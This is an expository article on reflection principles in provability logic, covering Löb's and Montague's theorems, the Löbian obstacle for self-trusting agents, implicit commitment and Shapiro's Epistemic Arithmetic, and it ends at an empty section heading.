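# Logics in which an agent can consistently accept that whatever it proves is true

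## The reflection schema and why an agent wants it

A reflection principle states that a formal system is sound, meaning that whatever the system proves is true. The simplest version is a list containing, for each sentence φ, the sentence "if φ is provable, then φ". Anyone who trusts the system they reason in seems to have good reason to accept the whole list. But Löb's theorem and Montague's theorem, from the 1950s and 1960s, imply that under ordinary assumptions, an agent (anything that reasons in a system and acts on its conclusions) that accepts the list for its own system ends up with a contradiction. Logicians, philosophers and researchers on the theory of rational agents have responded by changing the logic, or what "provable" means, so that an agent can consistently accept the list or something close to it.

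### Provability inside arithmetic

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. So a machine can check any purported proof line by line. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* presents it as seven elementary axioms about successor ("plus one"), addition and multiplication, together with the induction scheme:

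φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x+1)) → ∀x φ(x)

There is one such axiom for every formula φ(x), so PA has infinitely many axioms, though recognising one is routine.

PA is about numbers and not about sentences. Gödel got around this by giving every sentence φ a code number, written ⌜φ⌝, and giving every proof a code number too. "This is a proof of that sentence" then becomes a relation between two numbers, and PA has a formula Proof(p, x) for it. The provability predicate is

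Prov(x) = ∃p Proof(p, x)

which means that some number p codes a correct proof of the sentence with code x. Logicians usually shorten Prov(⌜φ⌝) to □φ. Note an asymmetry: if φ has a proof, a search through the numbers in order will eventually hit it, but if φ has none, the search just goes on forever. This is why PA is good at confirming that things are provable and much worse at confirming that they aren't.

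Löb isolated three facts about this predicate, simplifying a set of conditions that Hilbert and Bernays had introduced in 1939. The arguments that follow rely mainly on these three facts.

- Necessitation: if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. The proof of φ has some code number n, checking that n codes a proof of φ is a finite calculation, and PA can carry out any finite calculation.
- Distribution: PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, put one after the other and add ψ as a last line.
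- Introspection: PA proves □φ → □□φ. Roughly, PA can carry out the argument for necessitation itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls these the Löb conditions. The names above come from modal logic, the logic of operators such as "necessarily" and "someone knows that", where distribution is also called axiom K and introspection is called axiom 4. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) uses this vocabulary for agents that reason about their own knowledge. Necessitation applies only to theorems, so it does not give the implication φ → □φ, which would mean that every truth is provable.

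### The schema and its smallest instance

The reflection schema is the collection of all sentences

□φ → φ

with φ running over the sentences of the language. PA's theorems are all true of the natural numbers, so every instance of the schema for PA is true as well. What PA can prove is another matter.

When φ is 0=1, the instance is □(0=1) → 0=1. PA refutes 0=1, so within PA this instance is equivalent to ¬□(0=1), the statement that 0=1 has no proof. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a system that proves any contradiction also proves 0=1. The instance therefore expresses the consistency of the system, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA, if consistent, cannot prove it. Löb's theorem extends this result to every φ. PA proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ, in which case the implication is trivial.

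Adding the schema to PA as new axioms gives a stronger system, PA₁, which is also consistent. But the □ in the new axioms still means "provable in PA". PA₁ has its own provability predicate, and Löb's theorem applies to PA₁ just as it did to PA. Adding the schema for PA₁ gives PA₂, and so on. At each stage, an agent can prove the schema for the previous system but not for the one it is using. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, traces this progression of systems to Turing's work of 1939.

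Reflection is stated as a schema because the single sentence "everything provable is true" needs a predicate "true", and Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for arithmetic. Stating that sentence, the global reflection principle, requires adding truth as a new concept and choosing axioms for it. Uniform reflection lies between the schema and the global principle. It handles formulas with a variable: for every number n, if φ(n) is provable, then φ(n). Over weak base theories, uniform reflection is properly stronger than the plain schema, as Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) note in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, and this difference matters for agents.

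### A machine that cannot take its assistant's word

Mathematicians are used to the missing instances, which rarely get in their way. They are more awkward for an agent whose permission to act depends on what it has established. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver 2013) gives the following example, adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

A machine M reasons in a formal system S that includes PA. M may perform a certain action only once it has established a certain sentence A. To save effort, M builds an assistant M′ that searches for proofs in S and alerts M if it finds a proof of A. When M′ reports success, M concludes □A, the statement that S proves A, because it knows exactly how M′ works. But M needs A itself before it may act, and the step from □A to A is the instance □A → A of the reflection schema, which M does not have in general.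 If M′ made no mistake, S does prove A and so trivially proves this instance too, but M has no general way of reaching the instance except through the proof of A. The best M can do is fetch the proof from M′ and check every line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

In this version, M only wastes some work. In a second version, M has no assistant and finds a short argument that a proof of A exists, but the proof itself is astronomically long. M cannot run the check, so although it knows it could in principle prove A, it has no way to use that knowledge.

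Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) raised this difficulty under the name "Löbian obstacle" in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They were concerned with agents that build other agents and delegate action to them. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, still say that Löb's theorem creates serious obstacles for agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion.

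One simple fix is to leave the logic alone and widen M's permission, so that it may act on □A as well as on A. Weaver grants that this handles both versions above, but it fails in slightly more complicated cases. Suppose M proves the disjunction A ∨ □A. Either A holds, or A is provable and therefore holds, so M ought to act. But M may have no proof of either A or □A alone, and the widened permission requires one. With the schema, M could prove A immediately, since □A → A lets it derive A from the second disjunct.

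The other troublesome case involves a condition of the form "for every n, A(n)". M may be able to prove that each instance A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, and still be unable to prove the general statement. The plain schema is not enough here, because it only lets M infer each instance separately from that instance's provability. The general conclusion needs uniform reflection. An agent therefore wants at least the schema, and for some purposes a bit more.

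### Does accepting a system commit one to its soundness?

Unlike M, a mathematician who learns from a reliable colleague that a theorem follows from axioms they both accept will normally believe the theorem without reading the proof. According to the implicit commitment thesis, this is because anyone who accepts a system S is thereby committed to further statements that express S's soundness, although S does not entail them. Łełyk and Nicolai connect the idea with Turing's progressions and with Feferman's later work on how much mathematics is implicit in accepting the natural numbers.

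A common argument for the thesis is that the axioms of S are true and its rules preserve truth, so by induction on the length of a proof, everything S proves is true. Hence, if S proves φ, then φ. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, objects that this argument depends on a contested theory of truth, and that once someone accepts that theory, the reflection schema follows by ordinary deduction, so the commitment is no longer implicit in accepting S alone.

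Brauer's replacement is an argument from certainty. A statement is mathematically certain if there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Suppose someone is certain in this sense of the axioms of S, under a description of those axioms that they can grasp, but has grounds to doubt □φ → φ for some φ. Then there is a plausible scenario in which φ is provable from the axioms but false. If a consequence of the axioms fails in a scenario, some axiom fails there too, and certainty about the axioms excludes that. So there were no grounds for doubt. Brauer offers Robinson arithmetic, which is PA without induction, as a theory simple enough for this kind of certainty. The argument is attractive, but it relies heavily on the premise that provable consequences hold wherever the axioms do, and a critic may reply that this is soundness under another description. Brauer answers that the argument does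 not need scenarios, only the idea that a doubt about a conclusion is a doubt about its premises.

Halbach is much more sceptical. His "overthinking" objection is that the thesis could commit someone who accepts a reasonable theory to a contradiction. His main example starts from PA and adds a truth predicate that behaves properly with "not", "and" and "for all", even for sentences that themselves mention truth. This theory proves nothing new about numbers, and it is a natural setting for proving that logic is sound. The next stage adds the statement that everything the theory proves is true, and each later finite stage adds the same statement about the stage before it. Every arithmetical statement proved at these stages is true. But the union of the stages is ω-inconsistent, meaning that for some property it proves of each particular number that the number lacks the property, and also proves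 that some number has it. Another round of reflection, applied to the union, produces a contradiction.

It is not settled how much this damages the thesis. A defender can say that the starting theory was already unreasonable, and Halbach asks for more examples before anyone judges the objection. His example also uses global reflection with a truth predicate that applies to its own language, and he says he is still looking for natural theories that collapse under repeated use of the plain schema. The objection therefore leaves the case for accepting the schema over PA largely unaffected, but it does undermine the idea that an agent can always safely repeat the step of trusting its own reasoning. Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is a delusion, in which people construct an informal soundness proof and then forget the extra assumptions they used. Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and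 Implicit Commitment*, examines a sample of arguments for the thesis and finds them all inadequate.

M needs the reflection schema for whatever system it is currently reasoning in, and the thesis does not provide this even if it is right. Accepting PA commits M to the schema for PA, but once M adds that schema, it is reasoning in PA₁ and needs the schema for PA₁.

### Which provability, and which box

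Everything so far has concerned formal provability, which is derivability in one fixed system. Mathematicians also use "provable" more loosely, for whatever they can establish by arguments that they rightly accept. This is called informal (or absolute) provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Williamson's definition, on which a hypothesis is absolutely provable if a normal mathematical process could in principle lead to knowledge of it. The incompleteness theorems do not directly concern this notion. Gödel's second theorem shows that PA cannot derive its own consistency, but it leaves open whether mathematicians can establish it by a conclusive argument of some other kind.

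For formal provability, the schema is a substantive claim about a particular system, and it is false if that system proves something false. It is close to a truism for informal provability, because an argument for a falsehood doesn't count as an informal proof, just as a false belief doesn't count as knowledge. This is largely why several of the proposed logics are designed to describe informal provability, with the schema as something a correct account must include.

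A second choice, mostly independent of the first, is whether □ is a predicate or an operator. Prov(x) is a predicate: it applies to numbers, among them the code numbers of sentences that contain Prov. By the diagonal lemma, for any formula F(x) there is a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ F(⌜B⌝). Put "x is not provable" for F, and the result is a sentence λ with

λ ↔ ¬□λ

so that λ is, in effect, the claim that λ itself has no proof. λ is the natural test for any logic of provability that aims to include reflection. An operator, on the other hand, attaches directly to a sentence, the way "not" does. One forms □φ only after one has φ, so no sentence can contain itself, and nothing like λ arises unless someone adds the means to construct it. The notation is no guide here, because authors write □ for both; Weaver's □, for example, is a predicate.

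### GL, the logic of formal provability

The standard logic of formal provability is GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its □ is an operator, but each modal formula turns into a sentence of arithmetic once one chooses an arithmetical sentence for every letter and reads □ as Prov. GL contains all propositional tautologies, the distribution axiom, modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ), necessitation, and one characteristic axiom, known as Löb's axiom:

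□(□φ → φ) → □φ

Löb's axiom states Löb's theorem inside the system: if the reflection instance for φ is provable, so is φ. GL doesn't need introspection, □φ → □□φ, as a separate axiom because it can be derived. Let ψ be φ ∧ □φ. Since ψ implies φ, □ψ implies □φ, so φ implies □ψ → ψ. By necessitation and distribution, □φ implies □(□ψ → ψ). Löb's axiom then gives □ψ, which implies □□φ.

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that a modal formula is a theorem of GL if and only if PA proves every arithmetical translation of the formula. GL is also decidable, so a computer can determine whether PA proves a given propositional law for its own provability predicate.

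Reflection is not among those laws. If GL proved □⊥ → ⊥, where ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 0=1, it would also prove □⊥, by necessitation and Löb's axiom, and therefore ⊥. Reflection also fails in the models of GL, which consist of worlds and an accessibility relation between them. □φ holds at a world when φ holds at every world accessible from it. For □φ → φ to hold for every φ, each world would have to be accessible from itself. Löb's axiom rules this out because it requires every chain of accessible worlds to end, and a world accessible from itself would start an endless chain.

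GL also settles the status of λ in ordinary arithmetic. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that if the letter p occurs only inside a □ in a modal formula A, the condition p ↔ A has a solution that does not contain p. For p ↔ ¬□p the solution is ¬□⊥, so λ is provably equivalent to the consistency of PA. It is therefore true but unprovable in PA, and it causes no contradiction there. Adding the full schema for the system's own provability predicate makes λ provable, and necessitation then gives a contradiction.

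## Which assumptions contradict the schema

Deriving a contradiction from λ, reflection and necessitation takes six lines, each of which relies on an identifiable assumption. Any consistent logic that keeps the reflection schema has to block at least one of these lines. Löb's theorem and a later theorem of Richmond Thomason need more assumptions, but they also cover an agent that accepts only part of the schema and an agent that merely believes the schema about itself.

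### How a sentence can refer to itself

All three proofs start from the diagonal lemma, which gives, for any formula F(x), a sentence B equivalent to F(⌜B⌝). The construction of B uses a function d. If a formula A(x) has code number a, then d(a) is the code number of the sentence obtained by replacing x in A(x) with the numeral for a. This function is computable, so PA can express it and prove its value for each input.

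Let m be the code number of the formula F(d(x)), and let B be the sentence F(d(m)). B is the result of putting m in place of x in the formula with code number m, so B's code number is d(m). B therefore applies F to its own code number, and PA can prove this by calculation. B contains only a description of its code number, d(m), and not a copy of itself.

### Montague's theorem

In 1963 Richard Montague proved that the reflection schema for a predicate is inconsistent with necessitation. Halbach gives the argument as follows for any system that includes Robinson arithmetic.

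1. λ ↔ ¬□λ (diagonal lemma)
2. □λ → λ (reflection)
3. □λ → ¬□λ (from 1 and 2)
4. ¬□λ (from 3, by contraction)
5. λ (from 1 and 4)
6. □λ (from 5, by necessitation)

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other.

Line 4 follows from line 3 by contraction, the step from A → (A → B) to A → B. Since ¬□λ is short for □λ → ⊥, line 3 is □λ → (□λ → ⊥), and contraction removes one of the two copies of □λ. Informally, someone who assumes □λ uses the assumption once to get ¬□λ and again to contradict it. This step is easy to overlook because ordinary logic allows any number of uses of an assumption, but some logics restrict it.

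The proof uses neither distribution nor introspection, so the full schema still leads to a contradiction even if both are dropped. The proof also doesn't use the law of excluded middle (that every sentence is either true or false), so all six lines remain valid in intuitionistic logic, which rejects that law.

The argument is closely related to the proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which, as *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out, also needs only necessitation. If PA proved λ, it would prove □λ by necessitation and ¬□λ by the meaning of λ, so a consistent PA does not prove λ. Reflection, however, makes a system prove λ.

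Necessitation cannot be given up if □ expresses provability in the system in question. *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) points out that every provability predicate satisfies necessitation automatically, whereas distribution and introspection depend on how one writes the predicate. So restricting necessitation also changes what □ covers.

Montague concluded that treating necessity as a predicate of sentences means giving up virtually all of modal logic. In *Syntax, Truth, Paradox*, Halbach and Rossi (2024) ask their students which other notions the theorem affects. Knowledge is an obvious candidate, because what someone knows is true, and it seems that one can come to know a sentence by proving it. If □ is read as "known", λ becomes "this sentence is not known", and the argument is a version of the Knower paradox.

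### Löb's theorem

Montague's proof uses only one instance of reflection, the one for λ. But by Löb's theorem, keeping the schema for ordinary sentences while excluding λ and sentences like it still leads to a contradiction if the predicate satisfies distribution and introspection as well as necessitation.

Suppose the system proves □φ → φ for some φ. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "if x is provable, then φ", gives a sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → φ.

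1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) (diagonal lemma)
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ) (from 1)
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) (from 2, by necessitation)
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) (from 3, by distribution)
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) (from 4, by distribution)
6. □ψ → □□ψ (introspection)
7. □ψ → □φ (from 5 and 6, by contraction)
8. □φ → φ (the supposition)
9. □ψ → φ (from 7 and 8)
10. ψ (from 1 and 9)
11. □ψ (from 10, by necessitation)
12. φ (from 9 and 11)

Lines 2 to 7 show that if ψ is provable, then so is φ. A proof of ψ yields a proof of □ψ → φ, because ψ implies it, and introspection yields a proof of □ψ. Together these give a proof of φ. The reflection instance in line 8, □φ → φ, then completes a proof of □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so ψ is a theorem, and φ follows.

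Line 7 uses contraction. Lines 5 and 6 together give □ψ → (□ψ → □φ), because □ψ serves once as the premise of line 5 and once as the source of □□ψ. In *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2016) found that the corresponding proof of Gödel's second theorem needs contraction only for sentences that begin with □. Montague's proof also uses contraction on such a sentence, □λ. A logic that restricts contraction in general may still allow it for these sentences, as does a version of PA that Beklemishev and Shamkanov mention. Restricting contraction therefore blocks the proof only if contraction fails for provability statements.

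*The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, compares Löb's proof to Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that S is true. Then what S claims holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if S is true then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof uses "provable" in place of "true". A sentence and the claim that it is true can each be inferred from the other, but Löb's proof can move from □φ to φ only because of the supposition in line 8, so the result is a theorem about what follows from that supposition instead of a paradox.

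Taking ⊥ for φ in Löb's theorem gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so a theory that proves even the single instance □⊥ → ⊥ is inconsistent. Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin had asked in 1952, whether a sentence H is provable if it is equivalent to its own provability, meaning that the theory proves H ↔ □H. It is, because the equivalence includes □H → H, from which H follows by Löb's theorem.

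The theorem holds for any predicate □ that satisfies the three conditions, whether or not it means provability, so *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* can apply it to knowledge and belief. *The Unprovability of Consistency* observes that even the trivial predicate "x is the code of a sentence" satisfies the conditions.

Introspection does matter for Löb's theorem, because line 6 of the proof depends on it. In 1960 Solomon Feferman constructed a predicate with a built-in consistency check that still applies to exactly the theorems of PA. It satisfies necessitation and distribution but not introspection, and PA proves □⊥ → ⊥ for it. By Montague's theorem, PA still cannot prove the full schema for this predicate. So an agent without introspection can have some useful instances of reflection that Löb's theorem would otherwise rule out, as long as the instance for λ isn't among them.

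Merely weakening introspection is less promising. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) shows that Löb's theorem still holds under weaker variants of the principle, such as □φ → □□□φ. The proof starts from a sentence ψ equivalent to □□ψ → φ and otherwise needs only a few more rounds of necessitation and distribution.

Löb's theorem also holds inside the system, as Löb's axiom □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Let χ be this axiom. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to prove □χ → χ. Assume □χ and □(□φ → φ). Introspection gives □□(□φ → φ), and □χ with distribution then gives □□φ. Distribution also turns □(□φ → φ) into □□φ → □φ, so □φ follows. This proves □χ → χ, and therefore χ.

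### An agent that only believes the schema

Both theorems concern a system that proves reflection. A theorist could instead describe an agent from outside, with □φ meaning "the agent believes φ", and claim only that the agent takes its beliefs to be true. The theorist then accepts □(□φ → φ) for every φ but not □φ → φ. This looks much safer, since people often have false beliefs while trusting their own judgement.

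Thomason showed in 1980 that such an agent believes everything. Halbach and Rossi describe his proof as Montague's argument carried out within the scope of □.

1. □(λ ↔ ¬□λ) (necessitation for a theorem of arithmetic)
2. □(□λ → λ) (the schema)
3. □¬□λ (from 1 and 2, by distribution)
4. □λ (from 1 and 3, by distribution)
5. □□λ (from 4, by introspection)
6. □⊥ (from 3 and 5, by distribution)

Necessitation ensures that the agent believes the laws of logic, and distribution then lets it draw consequences from its beliefs. The step to line 3 uses contraction again, this time inside the box. Since every sentence follows from ⊥, one more use of distribution gives □φ for every φ.

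If we assume introspection, we need necessitation only for theorems of logic and arithmetic, such as the equivalence for λ. We don't have to assume that the agent believes the further theorems we derive from the schema.

Without introspection, necessitation can still take the agent from □λ to □□λ if it also covers theorems about □. At line 4 the theorist has proved □λ, so the rule gives □□λ, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. This is a stronger use of necessitation than in line 1, because the proof of □λ depends on the schema. Dropping introspection therefore blocks Thomason's conclusion only if necessitation also doesn't apply to □λ.

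The theorist's own system proves □⊥ but is still consistent, since all of Thomason's premises are true, and so is □⊥, if □φ just means "φ is a sentence". However, the system describes an agent whose beliefs are worthless. For machine M from the earlier example, which may act once it has established A, this would be about as bad as an outright contradiction, since M would count every action as permitted. So besides showing that a logic of belief is consistent, one has to check that □⊥ isn't a theorem.

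### Reflection for a weaker system is harmless

PA₁, which adds to PA the schema for provability in PA, avoids the contradiction. The first five lines of Montague's proof are still valid in PA₁. It proves two true sentences, λ and ¬□λ, where ¬□λ means that PA does not prove λ.

The sixth line fails because it infers that PA proves λ from the fact that PA₁ does, but the proof of λ used a reflection axiom that PA lacks. Necessitation still holds for theorems of PA, since □ expresses only provability in PA. Löb's proof fails for the same reason, since its eleventh line applies necessitation to a sentence proved using reflection. PA₁ is consistent because all its axioms are true of the natural numbers.

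Alexander (2012), in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, turned this observation into a general method. He divides a system's axioms into global and local ones, and allows necessitation only for sentences whose proofs use no local axiom. His main example adds a new predicate □ to PA. The axioms of PA, distribution and introspection are global, and reflection is local. He proves the system consistent by interpreting □φ over the natural numbers as "φ follows from the global axioms". The global axioms are all true under this interpretation, so whatever follows from them is true, and therefore every instance of reflection is true.

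The same division works for GL, the logic of formal provability. If the axioms of GL are global and reflection is local, the result is a consistent logic called GLS. It contains both □⊥ → ⊥ and Löb's axiom, which together imply ¬□(□⊥ → ⊥). So this instance of reflection is a theorem of GLS, and so is the statement that it is not provable in the sense of □.

This describes a reasoner well from outside, but it isn't quite what M needs. On Alexander's reading, the agent thoroughly trusts the global axioms, while a local axiom is true but the agent may not know it. If M doesn't know reflection, M cannot use it to get from □A to A. If M does use it, M's reasoning includes an axiom that □ doesn't cover. An assistant that searches through everything M could prove will then sometimes return proofs to which M's reflection axioms don't apply.

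In 1960 John Myhill proposed restricting necessitation by a sentence's form rather than its proof, applying it only to sentences of pure arithmetic. If □ is a new symbol, λ contains it, so the rule no longer applies to λ. Alexander objects that this restriction doesn't take into account where a sentence came from. Suppose Ψ is an arithmetical sentence that is true but not provable in PA, and someone wants to assert both Ψ and ¬□Ψ. Myhill's rule still gives □Ψ, because Ψ is purely arithmetical. Making Ψ local avoids this contradiction.

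Halbach and Rossi present a case in which restricting principles by the form of sentences fails to prevent a contradiction. Suppose that reflection and necessitation apply only to sentences without □, and that a truth predicate Tr obeys "Tr(⌜φ⌝) if and only if φ" for sentences φ without Tr. Each set of restricted principles is consistent alone, but the two together are inconsistent. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence γ equivalent to ¬Tr(⌜□γ⌝). This sentence counts as free of □ because □ occurs only inside the name of another sentence. The truth principle makes Tr(⌜□γ⌝) equivalent to □γ, so γ is equivalent to ¬□γ, and Montague's proof applies to γ as it did to λ.

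### The regress

Each system in the progression PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on has its own version of λ. For PA₁'s provability predicate □₁, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence λ₁ equivalent to ¬□₁λ₁, which PA₁ cannot prove. PA₂ proves λ₁ but likewise cannot prove λ₂.

The process doesn't end after infinitely many stages. In 1939, Turing collected the theorems of all the finite stages into a single logic, L_ω. A machine can still list the axioms of this union, so the union has its own provability predicate and λ, and one can add reflection again. The stages continue through the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. *The Unprovability of Consistency* follows a similar sequence for set theory, adding a consistency statement at each stage. That sequence runs up to the Church–Kleene ordinal, where the language of set theory can no longer capture the union of the earlier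 theories.

Feferman saw these progressions as a way to analyse mathematical thought, and he thought no single formal system was adequate for that purpose. The progressions are less encouraging for an agent, because even at the transfinite stages it cannot trust the system it is currently using.

One could accept this and replace "provable" or "known" with a series of predicates, one for each level. C. Anthony Anderson proposed such a hierarchy for knowledge. *The Paradox of the Knower revisited* argues that the paradox may support a distinction between levels of knowledge, but gives no reason to recognise a uniform hierarchy of knowledge predicates.

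### The ways out

An agent that wants reflection for its own current reasoning without a hierarchy must reject or reinterpret some step of Montague's proof. Much the same choices arise for the Knower paradox. *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria* (de Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi, 2023) reviews three responses drawn from provability logic alone.

- Give up self-reference, and with it line 1. If □ is an operator, the diagonal lemma no longer supplies λ. One can then read □φ simply as φ, which makes reflection, necessitation, distribution and introspection all trivially true, so they are jointly consistent. The same reading is impossible for a predicate, because it would define truth for the predicate's own language. Epistemic Arithmetic takes this exit. Donald Perlis, in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, argues that the safety comes entirely from the poorer language,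 since modal logics with equally strong means of self-reference are on no firmer ground than predicates.
- Restrict necessitation, and with it line 6. The agent may then prove λ without being able to conclude that λ is provable. The cost is that □ no longer covers everything the agent can prove.
- Change the plain reading of "provable", on which □φ means that some proof of φ exists. The Logic of Proofs names a particular proof instead, and other proposals build consistency or truth into the notion. Reflection becomes easier to justify, but one has to check whether □ still satisfies necessitation and whether the new notion is the one the agent needs.
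- Give up the implication in line 2 and keep a rule that allows the step from □φ to φ only when □φ is already a theorem. PA can adopt this rule without gaining any new theorems, because whatever PA proves to be provable really is provable. But the rule does not apply to assumptions, so it does not let M get from A ∨ □A to A.
- Change the logic. Without contraction for □λ, line 3 doesn't lead to line 4. A paraconsistent logic can instead accept both □λ and ¬□λ, because in such a logic a contradiction doesn't imply every sentence. Many-valued logics give sentences such as λ a status other than plain truth or falsity, and then have to say which classical inferences still hold. Intuitionistic logic blocks none of the six lines by itself, so Weaver's systems, which use it, must also change what the agent assumes about □.

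## Provability as an operator: Epistemic Arithmetic

Epistemic Arithmetic adds to PA an operator □ for informal provability. Because □ is an operator and not a predicate, the diagonal lemma cannot produce λ, and Montague's argument fails at its first line. An agent that reasons in this system can accept the whole reflection schema and necessitation too. The idea goes back to a short paper Gödel published in 1933. Much of the later debate is about what an agent loses by having an operator instead of a predicate.

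### Gödel's reading of S4

Gödel wanted to explain intuitionistic logic in terms a classical mathematician could accept. According to L. E. J. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism, a mathematical statement is true only if a proof of it exists. So "A or not A" is not a law of logic, since there may be neither a proof nor a refutation of A. *On Two Models* (2012) describes Gödel's goal as an exact interpretation of intuitionistic propositional logic within classical logic plus a provability operator. Roughly, the classical mathematician should read an intuitionist's assertion of A as "A is provable".

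The operator obeys the laws of the modal logic now known as S4. *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (2014) lists these laws as distribution, introspection, reflection and necessitation. GL has all of them except reflection, and has Löb's axiom instead. Gödel noticed that the □ of S4 cannot mean "provable in PA", because reflection and necessitation would then make PA prove its own consistency. The Logic of Proofs interprets S4 in another sense of provability by replacing □ with names for particular proofs. Stewart Shapiro instead treated informal provability as a basic notion and added it to arithmetic.

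### Shapiro's system

Shapiro's Epistemic Arithmetic (EA), published in 1985, consists of PA and the four S4 principles. Its induction scheme also covers formulas that contain □. Shapiro reads □φ as "it is ideally, or potentially, knowable that φ", and Horsten (*In Defense of Epistemic Arithmetic*, 1998) finds the four principles intuitively valid when □ expresses absolute provability. Most of this literature uses K instead of □.

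The operator can attach to a formula containing a variable, so EA distinguishes ∃x□φ(x) from □∃xφ(x). The first means that one can prove of some particular number that it has the property φ, and the second means only that one can prove that some number has it. But □ cannot attach to a variable that stands for the code number of a sentence, because the variable is a term and not a formula. "¬□x" is therefore ungrammatical, and the diagonal lemma cannot be applied to it.

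EA can also be interpreted by reading □φ as φ. Deleting every □ from a proof in EA leaves a proof in PA, because the S4 principles become trivial and the extra induction axioms become ordinary ones. So EA is consistent if PA is, and it proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not prove.

EA's □ can be read as provability in EA itself, so EA's consistency doesn't depend on □ being meaningless. On this theorem reading, □φ is true exactly when φ is true and EA proves φ, with any variables in φ first replaced by numerals. The definition isn't circular, because it settles the truth of each sentence from that of shorter ones. Reflection is true by definition. Introspection is true because EA can apply necessitation to anything it proves, and distribution is just as easy to check. Going through a proof line by line then shows that every theorem of EA is true, so the requirement that φ be true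 is redundant, and □φ is true exactly when EA proves φ.

Under the theorem reading, EA's reflection axioms are truths about provability in EA itself. Montague's theorem does not rule this out, because EA cannot prove that □ has this meaning. This becomes important once the agent knows how it works.

Whether every arithmetical truth is provable depends on the reading. If □φ just means φ, every arithmetical truth is trivially provable. Under the theorem reading, some are not, since PA's λ is true but EA does not prove it. EA is compatible with both answers, so it leaves open whether any arithmetical sentence is absolutely undecidable, meaning that no correct argument could establish either it or its negation. Horsten remarks that there is no consensus on this, or even on whether absolute provability is definite enough for the question to have an answer.

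### Intuitionistic arithmetic inside EA

Heyting arithmetic (HA) has the axioms of PA but uses intuitionistic logic. Shapiro extended Gödel's idea to translate every sentence A of HA into a sentence A* of EA. Horsten gives the clauses below. Some of their boxes are redundant, since □□φ is equivalent to □φ in EA.

| Sentence of HA | Translation into EA |
|---|---|
| atomic A | □A |
| A ∧ B | □A* ∧ □B* |
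| A ∨ B | □A* ∨ □B* |
| A → B | □(□A* → □B*) |
| ¬A | □¬□A* |
| ∀xA | □∀xA* |
| ∃xA | ∃x□A* |

Excluded middle, A ∨ ¬A, becomes (after simplification) □A* ∨ □¬□A*, which means that either A* is provable or one can prove that A* is unprovable. EA doesn't prove this in general. An existential sentence becomes the claim that one can find a particular example, as intuitionists require.

In 1984 Nicolas Goodman proved that the translation is faithful, meaning that HA proves A if and only if EA proves A*. Robert Flagg and Harvey Friedman gave a more elegant proof two years later. *Epistemic systems and Flagg and Friedman's translation* (2023) simplifies their proof by using a different translation from the epistemic system back to the intuitionistic one.

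Faithfulness is good evidence that □ behaves like constructive provability, but it doesn't show that the translation preserves meaning. For an intuitionist, a proof of A → B is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and EA can't express such methods, as Shapiro admits. Craig Smoryński concluded that the justification of EA as a joint codification of classical and intuitionistic mathematics is "nothing more than a pretense".

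Horsten thinks this goes too far. Defining a function as a set of ordered pairs doesn't preserve meaning either, yet it is an excellent formalisation. He grants that a faithfulness theorem is not enough, since classical arithmetic also translates faithfully into intuitionistic arithmetic and he knows of no logician who thinks that translation preserves meaning. But EA's clauses also closely follow Heyting's explanation of the connectives, which he gave before anyone had constructed such a translation. EA can also express mixed claims that neither PA nor HA can, such as ∃x□φ(x) → ∃yψ(y), which means that if one can find a number with property φ, then there is a number with property ψ, whether or not anyone could find it.

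Church's thesis, that any function for which people have an effective method is computable by a program, is another test of what EA can express. PA can't state the thesis because "effective method" is an informal notion. In Flagg's version in EA, if □∀x∃y□φ(x, y), and φ determines a function, then some program computes that function. Horsten finds this version imperfect. Suppose some arithmetical sentence χ is absolutely undecidable, and consider the function that is always 1 if χ is true and always 0 otherwise. A very simple program computes it, but nobody could prove any of its values under this description. So the converse of Flagg's principle looks false, whereas the converse of Church's thesis seems obviously true.

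An epistemic version of Church's thesis adds little to arithmetic. Halbach and Horsten (2000) proved in *Two Proof-Theoretic Remarks on EA + ECT* that every arithmetical sentence EA proves from this thesis is also provable in PA with uniform reflection for PA.

### What the operator cannot express

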